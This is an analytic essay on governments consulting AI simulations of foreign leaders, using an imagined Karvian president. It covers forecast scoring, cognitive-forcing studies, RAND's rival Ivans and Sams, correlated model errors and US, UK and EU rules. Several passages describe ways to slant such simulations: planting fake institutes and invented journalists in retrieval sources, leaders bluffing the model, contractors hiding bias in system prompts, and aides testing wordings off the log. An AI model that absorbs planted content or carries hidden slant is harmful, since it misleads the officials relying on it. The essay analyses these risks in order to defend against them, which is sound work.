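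Brandt thinks that the group may have reached the chatbots by luck. When a claim is new, reliable sources have not yet written about it, and a search returns mainly pages by the people who invented it. Similarly, a 2025 study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found that only about 5 per cent of chatbots' answers to questions about Kremlin claims repeated the disinformation, mostly where good sources were scarce. This is reassuring for most subjects but less so for simulated leaders, because officials are most likely to consult a simulated president in the first hours of a crisis, when reliable reports are few. Leaders of small countries also have thin records. If 40 pages discuss Verel's views on grain and someone adds 20 more, that person has supplied a third of the record.

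Other operations have tried to build sources that look trustworthy. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a group in Russia that had used ChatGPT to promote the "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes the institute's research papers, its index of national sovereignty, which flatters Russia, and its list of affiliated experts, at least three of whom had never heard of it. The institute disputed press reports of the findings. Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic websites.

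The posts reached few people, and OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of level three on a six-level scale of reach. But an operator who collects expert papers for a simulated adviser may need only one search result, so a paper with few readers could still end up in a persona file. There is no evidence that any of these papers did.

Invented journalists are another means of planting material in the documents a simulated adviser draws on. Brandt notes that in 2016 Russia used a false persona to place articles on real independent news sites. In 2025 the magazine Wired and Business Insider withdrew articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelance writer who apparently did not exist, though nobody showed a political motive. A ministry that admits only established publications to its document collection will exclude the Burke Institute but may still admit articles by invented journalists.

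### A leader who knows about the simulation

Leaders have long spoken with foreign analysts in mind. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told his American interrogator that he had let the world suspect he still had banned weapons because he feared looking weak to Iran. Verel could use a similar bluff to mislead the simulation of him, by making defiant speeches all spring for the ministry to add to its file. Checking for forgeries would not help the user, because the speeches would be real.

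Human analysts can fall for the same bluff, but a simulation gives the leader an extra advantage if it runs on a commercial model. His staff could buy access to that model, build their own simulated Verel and see how a draft speech changes its answers before he delivers it. The test would be rough, because they would not have the ministry's secret documents or the exact instructions it gave the model. They have no comparable way to test a speech on the ministry's Karvia specialist.

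Actions are harder to fake than speeches. In 2022 Verel recalled his ambassador and then signed an agreement, and he could not have staged this without real consequences. A persona file that gives actions more weight than speeches would make the simulation harder to manipulate, although a model may not follow that weighting.

No leader is known to have used silence or misdirection to distort a simulation of themselves. The Russian commentator Andrei Klintsevich, who accuses the CIA of rehearsing blackmail on an artificial Putin, doesn't recommend it either. According to Al Jazeera, he argues that Putin guards his private life too closely for an accurate copy, so the agency will probably simulate the people around him instead, and that Russia should build its own AI systems. But once a leader's advisers take such a simulation seriously, silence and misdirection are easy responses.

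### Human advisers slant advice too

Ministers have never had neutral advice. An ambassador may grow fond of the country where she serves, and a general who assesses a threat may also want the weapons it would justify. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied on an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who made up mobile biological weapons laboratories and said he had worked on them. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, presented the laboratories to the United Nations as fact.

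Afterwards, a presidential commission could question the intelligence officers about what they had known. Some said they had doubted Curveball and warned their superiors, while the CIA's former director said no such warning had reached him. In 2011 Curveball admitted to The Guardian that he had lied. This accountability came too late to affect the war, but there were people to question who remembered the events and had careers and reputations at stake.

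If the minister asks the simulated Verel why he threatened the pipeline, the model generates another answer, in which he might blame his generals again. He can't report that a contractor changed the ranking of his speeches, because the model has no record of the change. The minister has to question the people behind the simulation instead, but the aide can plausibly blame the model, the operator can blame the contractor, and the contractor can blame an update the developer made overnight.

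Investigators can rerun a simulation, whereas they can't restore an ambassador to her state of mind on the day she wrote a cable. If the ministry has kept the model, the file and the settings, they can remove a suspicious sentence and ask the question again to see whether the answers change. This test would have settled some arguments about Grok far faster than interviews could.

A slanted simulation can also do wider damage than a biased human adviser. A biased ambassador mainly affects the people who read her cables, and colleagues elsewhere may contradict her. If five departments and an ally consult the same simulated Verel, one sentence in his file changes the advice they all receive at the same time.

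## Which tests and working practices would limit the harm?

A ministry can test a simulated adviser before relying on it, and can change how staff question it and pass on its answers. A good test would be the better protection, but a single leader makes too few comparable decisions for one to be possible. Much therefore depends on working practices, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from research on other kinds of AI advice.

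### Keeping score

Nobody can check the forecast "Verel will react strongly". A forecast that he will recall his ambassador within seven days, with a probability of 90 per cent, is more useful because the ministry can compare it with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

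The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. Suppose a simulated adviser gives a probability of 90 per cent to each of a series of events, and 60 per cent of them happen. Its average score is:

0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

Someone who knew nothing about Karvia and always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. The adviser's score is worse, even though most of the events it rated as likely did happen, because confident mistakes count heavily in the score.

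If f is the probability that the adviser gives every time and q is the share of events that happen, the average score is:

average score = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part measures the gap between the stated probability and the real frequency. The second part depends only on the events and is 0.24 here.

| Probability given every time | Average score if 60% of the events happen |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
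| 60% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

If 60 per cent of events happen, an adviser that always gives a 60 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. To do much better, the adviser has to distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. If it gave 90 per cent to every event that happened and 10 per cent to every event that didn't, it would score 0.01.

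A simulation of Verel that gets seven decisions out of ten right can still score no better than one that always says 50 per cent. If it gave a probability of 90 per cent each time, both would have a Brier score of 0.25. A short test can also make a poor simulation look good. A simulation with a true hit rate of 60 per cent has a 17 per cent chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, and if it also gave 90 per cent each time, it would then score better than always saying 50 per cent.

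The number of forecasts needed to estimate a hit rate p within a given margin, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, is about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

To measure a hit rate near 60 per cent with a margin of five percentage points, the ministry would need 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 370 forecasts. If Verel faced five comparable disputes a year, collecting them would take 74 years. With 20 forecasts the margin is about 21 points, so the ministry could hardly tell a good adviser from a coin toss.

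The ministry can collect forecasts faster by simulating many leaders, but this tests how well the method works in general, and Verel may be an exception. Errors in forecasts about the same leader also tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, ten forecasts about one leader provide only about as much information as five independent ones, and the ministry would need ten forecasts for each of about 70 leaders to match 370 independent forecasts. It could also ask about minor events, which are plentiful, such as whether Verel will attend a summit, but a simulation that predicts these well may still misjudge him in a crisis.

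The ministry can't score its most important forecast, of what Verel will do if it closes its ports, unless it closes them.

### Past crises and blind comparisons

Back-testing, or testing a forecaster on past events, supplies more cases. The operator gives the model only the information available before a decision and asks what the leader will do. But the model's training data may include how the crisis ended. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, warn that test items can leak into training data, which already covers famous crises.

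The safest way to prevent a model from relying on memory is to test it on events that took place after its training data ended, as Kreutner and colleagues did with votes in the European Parliament. For a new model, this may leave only a few months of events. The operator can also change the names and places in older cases, though a model may still identify the Cuban missile crisis. The operator can ask the model, out of character, to identify each crisis and say how it ended, then drop every case it identifies. A model that does much better on events before its cutoff than on later ones is probably relying on memory.

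The persona file can give away the answer too. Someone who writes a file today about a leader in 2019 knows which of his traits turned out to matter. The writer should therefore use only documents from before the decision and, ideally, not know which crisis the test will cover. The choice of crises can also skew the results. Historians write more about disputes that became dangerous than about those that fizzled out, so a simulation that always predicts escalation could score well.

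A more practical test is a blind comparison with regional experts, which shows whether the simulation does better than the people the ministry already employs. The experts and the simulation receive the same file and give probabilities for the same events. An editor removes the names and puts the answers in one format, and someone who doesn't know who wrote which answer scores them later. The comparison still needs many cases. Even the large gap between scores of 0.33 and 0.25 in the example above would, on average, only just reach statistical significance after about 90 forecasts.

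If there are no outcomes to score, other specialists can check the anonymous answers for factual errors and omissions. They are likely to catch an invented pipeline. Their opinion of which answer sounds most like Verel is much less useful, because experts on Daniel Dennett often mistook a machine's answers for his. The main drawback is how much of the experts' time this takes. A ministry that bought the simulation because it lacked experts may not be able to run the comparison.

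### Testing smaller tasks

Pozniak and Sania, of Harvard's Belfer Center, give three main reasons why foreign policy is hard to test. A government has an almost unlimited choice of moves, and it can even negotiate away the institutions that enforce the rules. The truth is hard to establish, because leaders hide their preferences and nobody can observe what would have happened under another policy. People also disagree about what counts as success. A government may want security, trade and re-election at the same time, so choosing what to score is partly political.

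They then looked for tests of AI in foreign policy in research published between 2018 and April 2026. They screened 79,954 records, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 relevant papers. Five tested models on real-world foreign policy, including the war-game studies by Lamparth and colleagues and by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues. The other seven used substitutes such as the board game Diplomacy.

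The count of five direct tests is more informative than the percentage, because most of the 79,954 records had nothing to do with foreign policy. The count is probably too low. It omits the CSIS benchmark, which Pozniak and Sania cite elsewhere in the paper, and they acknowledge that governments and their suppliers may have secret tests. But even several times as many papers would be a small body of research for such consequential decisions.

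Pozniak and Sania propose testing a model on limited tasks, each with a clear output and a person responsible for what happens next, rather than asking whether it is good at foreign policy. The table applies their five examples to Karvia.

| Task | What a test could check |
|---|---|
| Mapping actors and their constraints | Does the answer include Verel's finance minister, give a source and mark what is unknown? |
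| Detecting signs of escalation | Do the stated risks match later events, and does the answer keep the caveats? |
| Generating options | Are the options legal, and does at least one avoid escalation? |
| Reviewing draft wording | Does the answer quote the clauses correctly and flag ambiguous ones? |
| Tracking compliance with an agreement | Does the answer pass conflicting evidence to a person? |

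The ministry can repeat many of these checks hundreds of times, because the documents contain the right answers. For example, it could count how many of a simulated Verel's claims have no support in his file, which would reveal the simulation's habit of inventing pipelines. However, none of the five tasks is to predict a leader's decision, so a model could pass every test and still be wrong about Verel. The proposal therefore suits simulated counsellors better than simulated counterparts.

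Pozniak and Sania also recommend comparing people alone, the model alone and the two together. This matters because a model that scores well alone may still worsen its users' judgements.

### Writing down a judgement first

If an official writes down a probability before reading the simulation's transcript, the simulation hasn't influenced that estimate. This addresses anchoring and lets the ministry measure how much the simulation changed the official's mind.

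The experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) included this practice. It showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when it was uncertain. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before they accept advice. They had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

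| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut over-reliance by a quarter without reducing overall accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people who had never seen its advice did far better than either group that had seen it. The advice still improved overall results because the AI was usually right, but a ministry can't assume that a simulated leader will be.

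The experiment used nutrition questions, not persona simulations, and its figures combine all three designs, so they don't show that deciding first works better than waiting. The pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues also made their own estimates first, and the AI still swayed them. An official who records her judgement first may therefore still abandon it, so the briefing should include both her first estimate and her revised one.

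The practice takes only a few minutes, but people may resent it. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), users gave the lowest ratings to the forcing designs that reduced over-reliance most. A ministry that chooses safeguards by asking staff which ones they like could easily drop the most effective ones.

### Asking about assumptions

An on-screen prompt can also ask the user to examine an answer before accepting it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts on 214 people using an AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a draft and a plan of the steps behind it. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third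 group did both, and a fourth did neither.

Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if question was more helpful, another sign that users are poor judges of these safeguards. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that combining the prompts may be ineffective or even harmful.

In the Karvian case, the prompt might be, "What does this answer assume about who influences Verel?" An analyst who reads that Verel's generals have urged him to close a pipeline would have to notice the assumption that Verel listens to them, and could then check the file. This goes beyond the experiment, which involved neither personas nor foreign policy. A simulated leader also produces a speech rather than a plan, so the assumptions may be harder to find. If the analyst asks the model to list them, it may invent some of those too.

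People may also learn to click through a familiar prompt without thinking. The nutrition experiment took an average of 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether a forcing design still works after months of daily use.

### Labels that survive copying

The label on a simulated claim should be hard to remove from the sentence, because a label on the chat log doesn't help the minister if the word "simulated" disappears before the claim reaches her briefing. For example, a writer could put "In run 212, the language model invented or inferred the claim that Verel's generals have urged a closure". The run number lets a reader find the original answer and the documents behind it. But this wording is clumsy, and a writer in a hurry can still cut it.

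The closest research on what senior officials need to know is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned it. The researchers consulted 30 people, including intelligence analysts, in interviews and focus groups, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials received intelligence about election security that supposedly came from an AI system. The study covered intelligence from machine learning in general, not persona simulations.

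The officials were more sceptical of this intelligence than they usually are of other sources. They wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret, and they trusted AI more to detect events than to explain their causes. One felt too ignorant about AI to make a decision. Their caution is reassuring, but they had reminders to be careful that a minister reading one sentence in a long briefing would not have. They knew that researchers were watching them, the discussion was about AI, and a technical expert was there to answer questions.

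Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting technical information in layers, with a main assessment that anyone can read and details of the system's performance and limits available on request. Participants in their study generally thought that most final products need only state that analysts used AI. Hughes and colleagues advise against labelling every minor use, partly because too much detail about a tool may lead readers to give it more weight. This approach is sensible for a program that translates documents, but a simulated leader's opinion needs its own label, because the minister can't tell from a general note about AI which sentence the model made up.

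Hughes and colleagues also propose that analysts reduce the technical measures of a system's uncertainty to its accuracy and historic consistency, and combine these into one confidence rating. The rating then helps analysts choose from British intelligence's standard terms for probability. For most leader simulations, the ministry would have no accuracy figure to enter, so it would be more honest to rate them "untested". It could easily measure consistency by repeating the question, but if it mistook agreement between runs for a record of success, the confidence rating would make an untested simulation look reliable.

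No one appears to have published an experiment on whether ministers notice such labels under time pressure. The pathologists gave the AI's estimates more weight when they had only ten seconds, which suggests that labels may help least in a crisis. Hughes and colleagues recommend short, optional expert briefings just before major decisions. These could remind a minister where a claim came from, but busy ministers can skip them.

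### Fixed questions and complete logs

A run number is useful only if the ministry keeps a record of the run. A complete log contains every answer, the exact question, the model version, the persona file, the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings and the name of the person who asked. The minister can use it to check whether her aide chose one convenient transcript out of 50, and investigators can examine it afterwards. Wolfe called for audits of the model's decisions after the NATO game for a similar reason.

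If the ministry uses a commercial model, an aide can still get round the log by testing wordings on a private account until one makes the simulated Verel back down, then entering that wording once in the official system. The log will show a single run that appears honest.

Fixing the question in advance makes this harder. Before the first run, someone other than the aide writes down the question, the number of runs and how the ministry will report the results. The briefing then includes all of them. The same person can also prepare several neutral wordings of the question. If the share of runs in which Verel retaliates ranges from 35 per cent under one wording to 80 per cent under another, the minister learns more from that range than from a narrow margin of error around either figure.

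The more runs of a simulation staff can choose from, the more likely they are to find one that supports the answer they want. Fixing the question in advance should limit this, and medical researchers register their outcomes before a trial for much the same reason. No published study has tested the practice on simulated advisers, so the case for it rests mainly on this statistical argument. A fixed question may turn out to be a bad one, and a crisis may change before anyone has agreed on the wording. Staff should therefore be free to ask new questions, as long as the briefing marks those answers as exploratory.

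The logs cost little to store but are dangerous to keep. A foreign spy who obtained a list of everything a minister has asked about Verel would learn what her government is considering. Even with a log, investigators can't rerun the question if the developer has withdrawn the model, unless the ministry has its own copy.

### RAND's Ivans and Sams

A single persona file makes one theory of a leader look like the leader himself. In the 1980s, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used computer programs to stand in for the Soviet and American leaderships in war games, and it dealt with this problem by building several rival versions of each. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) called the Soviet versions "Ivans" and the American ones "Sams".

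Each of these programs was a large set of if-then rules rather than a language model. Under one rule, a particular Ivan treated NATO mobilisation as warning of a conventional war in Europe. RAND wrote the rules in a programming language close to English so that analysts could read, argue about and change them.

To create an Ivan, an analyst wrote a short essay on his view of the world, strategy, values and temperament, then filled in a checklist, sketched how he would think in a few important situations, and wrote principles to guide the rules. *Characterizing the Temperaments of Red and Blue Agents* (Kahan, Schwabe and Davis, 1985) described how to turn a leader's general outlook into a list of attributes, such as willingness to take risks. Some attributes had priorities in case they conflicted. For example, a leader might be committed to defending a territory with nuclear weapons but also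 opposed to using them first, and the priorities determined which had more influence.

Davis and colleagues wanted rival Ivans because no one was truly an expert on how Soviet leaders would behave in a nuclear war. They pointed out that there had been very few superpower crises and no superpower wars. With several Ivans, specialists didn't have to agree on one best estimate, and they could see which assumptions they disagreed on.

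Davis and colleagues at RAND thought that nobody could validate the programs in the usual sense, and proposed three other standards. The programs should usually perform as well as human control teams in war games, take into account the factors that experienced people thought important, and help analysts think more clearly. Davis and colleagues expected human analysts to laugh at some of the programs' pronouncements and overrule them. Kahan and colleagues, also at RAND, didn't claim that the results would be reliable predictions, even if the temperament was right.

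A ministry could write three files for Verel. In one he is a merchant who bluffs but wants to trade, in another he is a proud man who can't bear humiliation, and in the third his generals make the decisions. Suppose that in simulations, closing the ports leads to talks only with the merchant, while a small tariff leads to talks with all three. Whether closing the ports would lead to talks then depends on which file is accurate, and the ministry needs better information about the generals. It should not conclude that the chance of talks after a closure is one in three, because it chose how many files to write and gave no evidence for any of them.

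Rival personas can fail if they differ only in how they speak. Readers could trace an Ivan's decision to a rule, but rivals produced by the same language model share its hidden tendencies. In the war game by Lamparth and colleagues, even extreme descriptions of the players did not significantly change the decisions. An operator should therefore check that the three Verels choose different actions before showing them to a minister. The minister may also pick the Verel she already believes in, and each rival takes time to write, test and read.

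Interest in the idea has continued since the Soviet Union collapsed. Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, discuss how to design families of models for war games that use newer kinds of AI.

### Several models, one mistake

Giving the same file to models from different companies helps show what the model adds to the answer. If one simulated Verel closes the pipeline and another calls for talks, the minister knows that the file alone doesn't determine the answer. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because they may make the same mistake.

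*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one multiple-choice test, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. More accurate models tended to agree on more of their errors, so buying better models may make this problem worse.

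*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All the models failed the same 160 questions, and on one of these they all chose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. On questions that models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting could not show which one.

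A vote may still be better than picking a model at random. The researchers had an answer key that identified the best model, but a ministry has no such key for Verel. The tests also used ordinary models on questions with known answers, so they don't measure how often simulated leaders share an error. They are still good reason not to count five simulations of Verel that agree as five independent opinions.

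Using several models also requires several contracts and security reviews, and a secret network may have only one approved model. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared suppliers could cause related failures across ministries and allies. Two allies might each consult several models but still use the same ones.

### Builders, users and specialists

If the same person writes Verel's file, asks the question and briefs the minister, nobody else has much chance to notice a slant. If different people do these jobs, an operator who wants a warlike Verel can't also choose how to present him. Users should still be able to read the file, so that they can check what an answer is based on, but they should not be able to change it, and the system should record every edit.

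Kahan and colleagues suggested a useful check on such a file, called "backtranslation". A specialist who sees only the list of a leader's attributes writes a description of the leader from it. If this differs in important ways from the description used to make the list, there was an error in making the list or in interpreting it. The check tests whether the file expresses its writer's theory of the leader, not whether that theory is right. Even RAND built its first Ivans and Sams from experts' published writings, and planned to consult the experts themselves only once the larger system was ready.

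Hughes and colleagues recommend a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence analysis, alongside teams in each agency that assess a system for a particular problem. A simulated leader would most need the agency team's assessment, because a model that is secure and works well in general may still simulate Verel poorly. There is no direct evidence that separating the jobs of building and using a persona simulation reduces manipulation. Separation also requires more staff, slows urgent changes to the file, and fails if the builders and users share a superior who wants a particular answer.

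The other safeguards work much better if the ministry keeps people who know Karvia. Hughes and colleagues note that analysts need more knowledge of the subject than the model has to catch irrelevant or poorly judged AI answers, and they admit that this isn't guaranteed. A specialist can recognise an invented pipeline immediately, without having to find and read the file as a generalist would.

Specialists can also weaken their own position. *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty*, from Cambridge Judge Business School, describes research on experts who used technology to present projections of the future to laypeople. When the experts fully embraced it, the future looked so certain that people no longer saw a need for their guidance. Experts who used the projections selectively and kept an appropriate amount of uncertainty visible remained essential. The research did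 not study ministries, but a Karvia specialist who presents the simulation's 80 per cent as a finding may likewise persuade the budget office that the ministry can do without her.

Keeping her is expensive, especially if Karvia causes no trouble for years. Checking the simulation's claims by hand also takes up some of the time it was supposed to save. She needs to record her own forecasts before she sees the simulation's, even in quiet years when nobody has asked for them, so that they provide an independent comparison.

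## What do current rules require of governments?

Suppose an American intelligence analyst is preparing a briefing for the president on the grain dispute with Karvia. The agency's simulation of President Tomas Verel has threatened to close the Ostra pipeline. The analyst writes: "Verel is likely to close the pipeline. His generals have urged this since the spring."

None of the main American, British or European rules on government AI mentions persona simulations, so how they apply to this sentence is open to interpretation. Several general rules would probably cover it, and they might require the analyst to disclose that AI contributed to the briefing, but not to say in the text that a language model made up the generals' opinion.

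### American standards for analysis

Congress ordered common standards for intelligence analysis in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false reports of Iraqi weapons. This led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (McMahon, 2024). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, published the directive as *Analytic Standards* (2015). According to the official web page *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved the standards again in June 2023. The standards don't mention AI, but they apply to every analytic product, so they cover a briefing however the analyst produced it.

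Directive 203 requires the analyst to identify the sources and methods behind a judgement and describe their quality. Here, the analyst would have to say that the claim about the generals comes from one run of a language model and that nothing in the persona file supports it. The analyst must also separate information from assumptions, explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong, and assess plausible alternatives, such as Verel recalling his ambassador instead. An analyst who did all this would probably cut the claim about the generals from the briefing.

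The directive also defines terms for probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent. In the earlier ambassador example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would reduce the outcome's share of runs from 60 to 47 per cent, changing "likely" to "roughly even chance". Analysts must explain the basis for their uncertainty, which should stop them from presenting a count of runs as a forecast, but the directive has no rule about such counts.

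Each agency evaluates its own products against these standards. ODNI also reviews products from selected fields or regions and reports its findings to Congress. An ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. The reviews cover finished products, so the president may read about the invented generals before reviewers notice them.

A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (number 206), requires a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source or a judgement depends on one. Its definition of a source includes people, documents, quotations, databases and tweets, so a simulation's answer would probably count. The endnote should point to the most original source available. For "Karvia does not bargain under threat", that is Verel's 2021 speech, but for the generals' advice it is only the chat log. The agency must keep a record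 of short-lived sources, such as chat transcripts, for at least a year.

Directive 206 applies only to the types of product that agencies have designated. In a crisis, an agency may also send a briefing and add the sources up to 30 days later. The president may have closed the ports by then. Neither directive covers a White House aide who works outside the intelligence agencies and personally questions a simulated Verel.

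### Later rules on citing and labelling AI

In December 2024, ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard on citing public and commercial information that also covers generative AI. It applies to analysis drawing on all kinds of sources, according to Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer quoted by Federal News Network. Pangea Research, which publishes guides to open-source intelligence, says analysts must give enough detail about an AI tool for readers to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it.

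*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, by the data company Babel Street, reproduces a model citation that names the AI platform and quotes the full prompt, a request for a report on the city of Beijing. This format would work well for an analyst who types "Answer as President Verel of Karvia", because the endnote would reveal the role play. But in a purpose-built leader simulation, the role is in the system prompt and the analyst types only "What will you do if we close our ports?" An endnote that quoted this question could look like a record of an interview with the real Verel. It is also unclear whether a standard for public and commercial information covers an in-house simulation that draws on secret cables.

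ODNI's directive *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, signed in January 2025, is the closest American rule to a labelling requirement. It requires agencies to tell recipients, for example through a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies may omit the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect sources and methods.

Most of the directive does not apply to free public chatbots that an agency uses without modification and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asked one to play Verel would therefore not have to notify the president under this rule, though ICS 206-01 might still require a citation.

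The directive also requires agencies to audit their AI systems periodically, test them for unexpected changes in performance and enter each model in a central registry. If an expected change to a system could seriously disrupt another agency's work, the agency making the change must give at least 30 days' notice. These are useful checks on the underlying model, but one model can simulate many leaders, and the directive doesn't require a separate entry or test for each persona.

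It is uncertain how much of this directive still applies, because it relied on a presidential memorandum that Donald Trump has since revoked. ODNI also based the directive on the National Security Act and other laws, so it did not necessarily lapse with the memorandum.

### The 2024 framework and its replacement

The revoked document was National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024. Its companion, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), governed AI used in national security systems. It required risk controls for some uses of AI and banned others, including issuing reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without adequately warning readers of this.

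That ban was the closest American policy had come to protecting the final reader. It would have applied to a briefing made up entirely of the simulated Verel's answers, but it might not have applied to the analyst's briefing, because a single paragraph drawn from a cable would mean that the analysis no longer relied solely on AI.

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced the Biden memorandum and its "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and calls for them to be tested and validated. It bars the use of AI to "embed ideological bias" and makes agency heads accountable for complying with this and with civil liberties law. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system without the government's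 approval, an issue the Pentagon and Anthropic have fought over in court.

None of these provisions requires a warning to the reader. The order gave officials 90 days, until early September, to write a new policy on AI in national security systems, and a classified annex was due at the same time. There is no public sign that the policy has appeared. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether it restores the warning, and the annex could contain such a rule without their knowing.

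### Civilian agencies and "unbiased AI"

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the rules for AI in the rest of the federal government. Its two memoranda of April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, exempt national security systems, so they would not cover the intelligence analyst. They would apply if the Department of Agriculture used an unclassified simulation of Verel to plan grain exports.

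M-25-21 requires testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring, but only for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on matters such as rights, safety or critical infrastructure. Officials could argue that a simulation falls outside this category because it was only one input among many. They may sincerely believe this even if the simulation anchored their judgement.

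A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, sets out two "unbiased AI" principles for the language models that agencies buy. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), models must be politically neutral, and truthful when users want facts or analysis. A persona simulation may conflict with the truthfulness principle, since a realistic Verel may have to lie. But the executive order behind the memorandum allows ideological judgements that the user has prompted or can readily see. A persona chosen by the user would therefore probably be acceptable, but a slant that a contractor hid in the system prompt would not.

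The memorandum could also help to expose such a slant. Agencies may require a contractor that didn't develop the model itself to disclose, among other things, its system prompts, fine-tuning and filters. This information goes to the agency that buys the simulation, so the president would not see it unless someone passed it on. The agency can end the contract if the contractor refuses to correct a violation.

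M-26-04 also exempts national security systems, but it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. In October 2026, the Pentagon issued contract templates to enforce the principles. DefenseScoop's account, which The Vanguard USA relayed, doesn't mention how the templates treat national security systems.

An order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, so a search for changes to these rules needs to include both terms. The legal definition remains the same for now, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).

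### Britain and Europe

For an analyst working for the British prime minister, the main general guidance would be the AI Playbook for the UK Government, published in February 2025. Its ten principles include meaningful human control and openness about the use of AI. The playbook is not legally binding, and departments largely check their own compliance.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard also requires central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect it. A simulated Verel might qualify if it helped to decide a tariff, but departments can withhold information on grounds such as national security.

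The Aqua Book, an older British guide first published by the Treasury in 2015, goes further on validation. It calls for departments to check the analytical models behind their decisions, with more rigorous checks when more is at stake. Someone should confirm both that a model works as intended and that it suits the question. If officials treated the simulated Verel as an analytical model, they would have to show that it suits a question about his decisions, but they may well regard it as a chatbot instead.

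The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would not normally cover an intelligence service's simulation. It would probably cover a trade ministry's simulation of Verel, as well as a system the ministry shared with the intelligence service, because the shared system would no longer be used exclusively for national security.

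Even then, the ministry would have few duties, because the Act's strictest requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight, apply to uses it lists as "high-risk". The list includes recruitment, policing and credit scoring, but not advising a prime minister on a foreign leader.

The Act's transparency duties are broader, but they would not reach the prime minister:

| Transparency duty | Effect on the briefing |
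|---|---|
| Developers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI | Informs the official who questions the simulation, but not the prime minister who reads the briefing |
| Developers must mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect | The mark would probably disappear when the official summarises the answer |
| Users must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public | Does not apply, because the briefing is confidential |
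| Users must disclose deepfakes | Does not apply, because the Act's definition covers images, audio and video but not text |

The last duty could apply if the ministry gave the simulated Verel a realistic voice and played the recording to the prime minister. National authorities would check compliance. The law would then protect the prime minister from mistaking the recording for the real Verel, but this protection would not extend to written text that the prime minister took as Verel's opinion.

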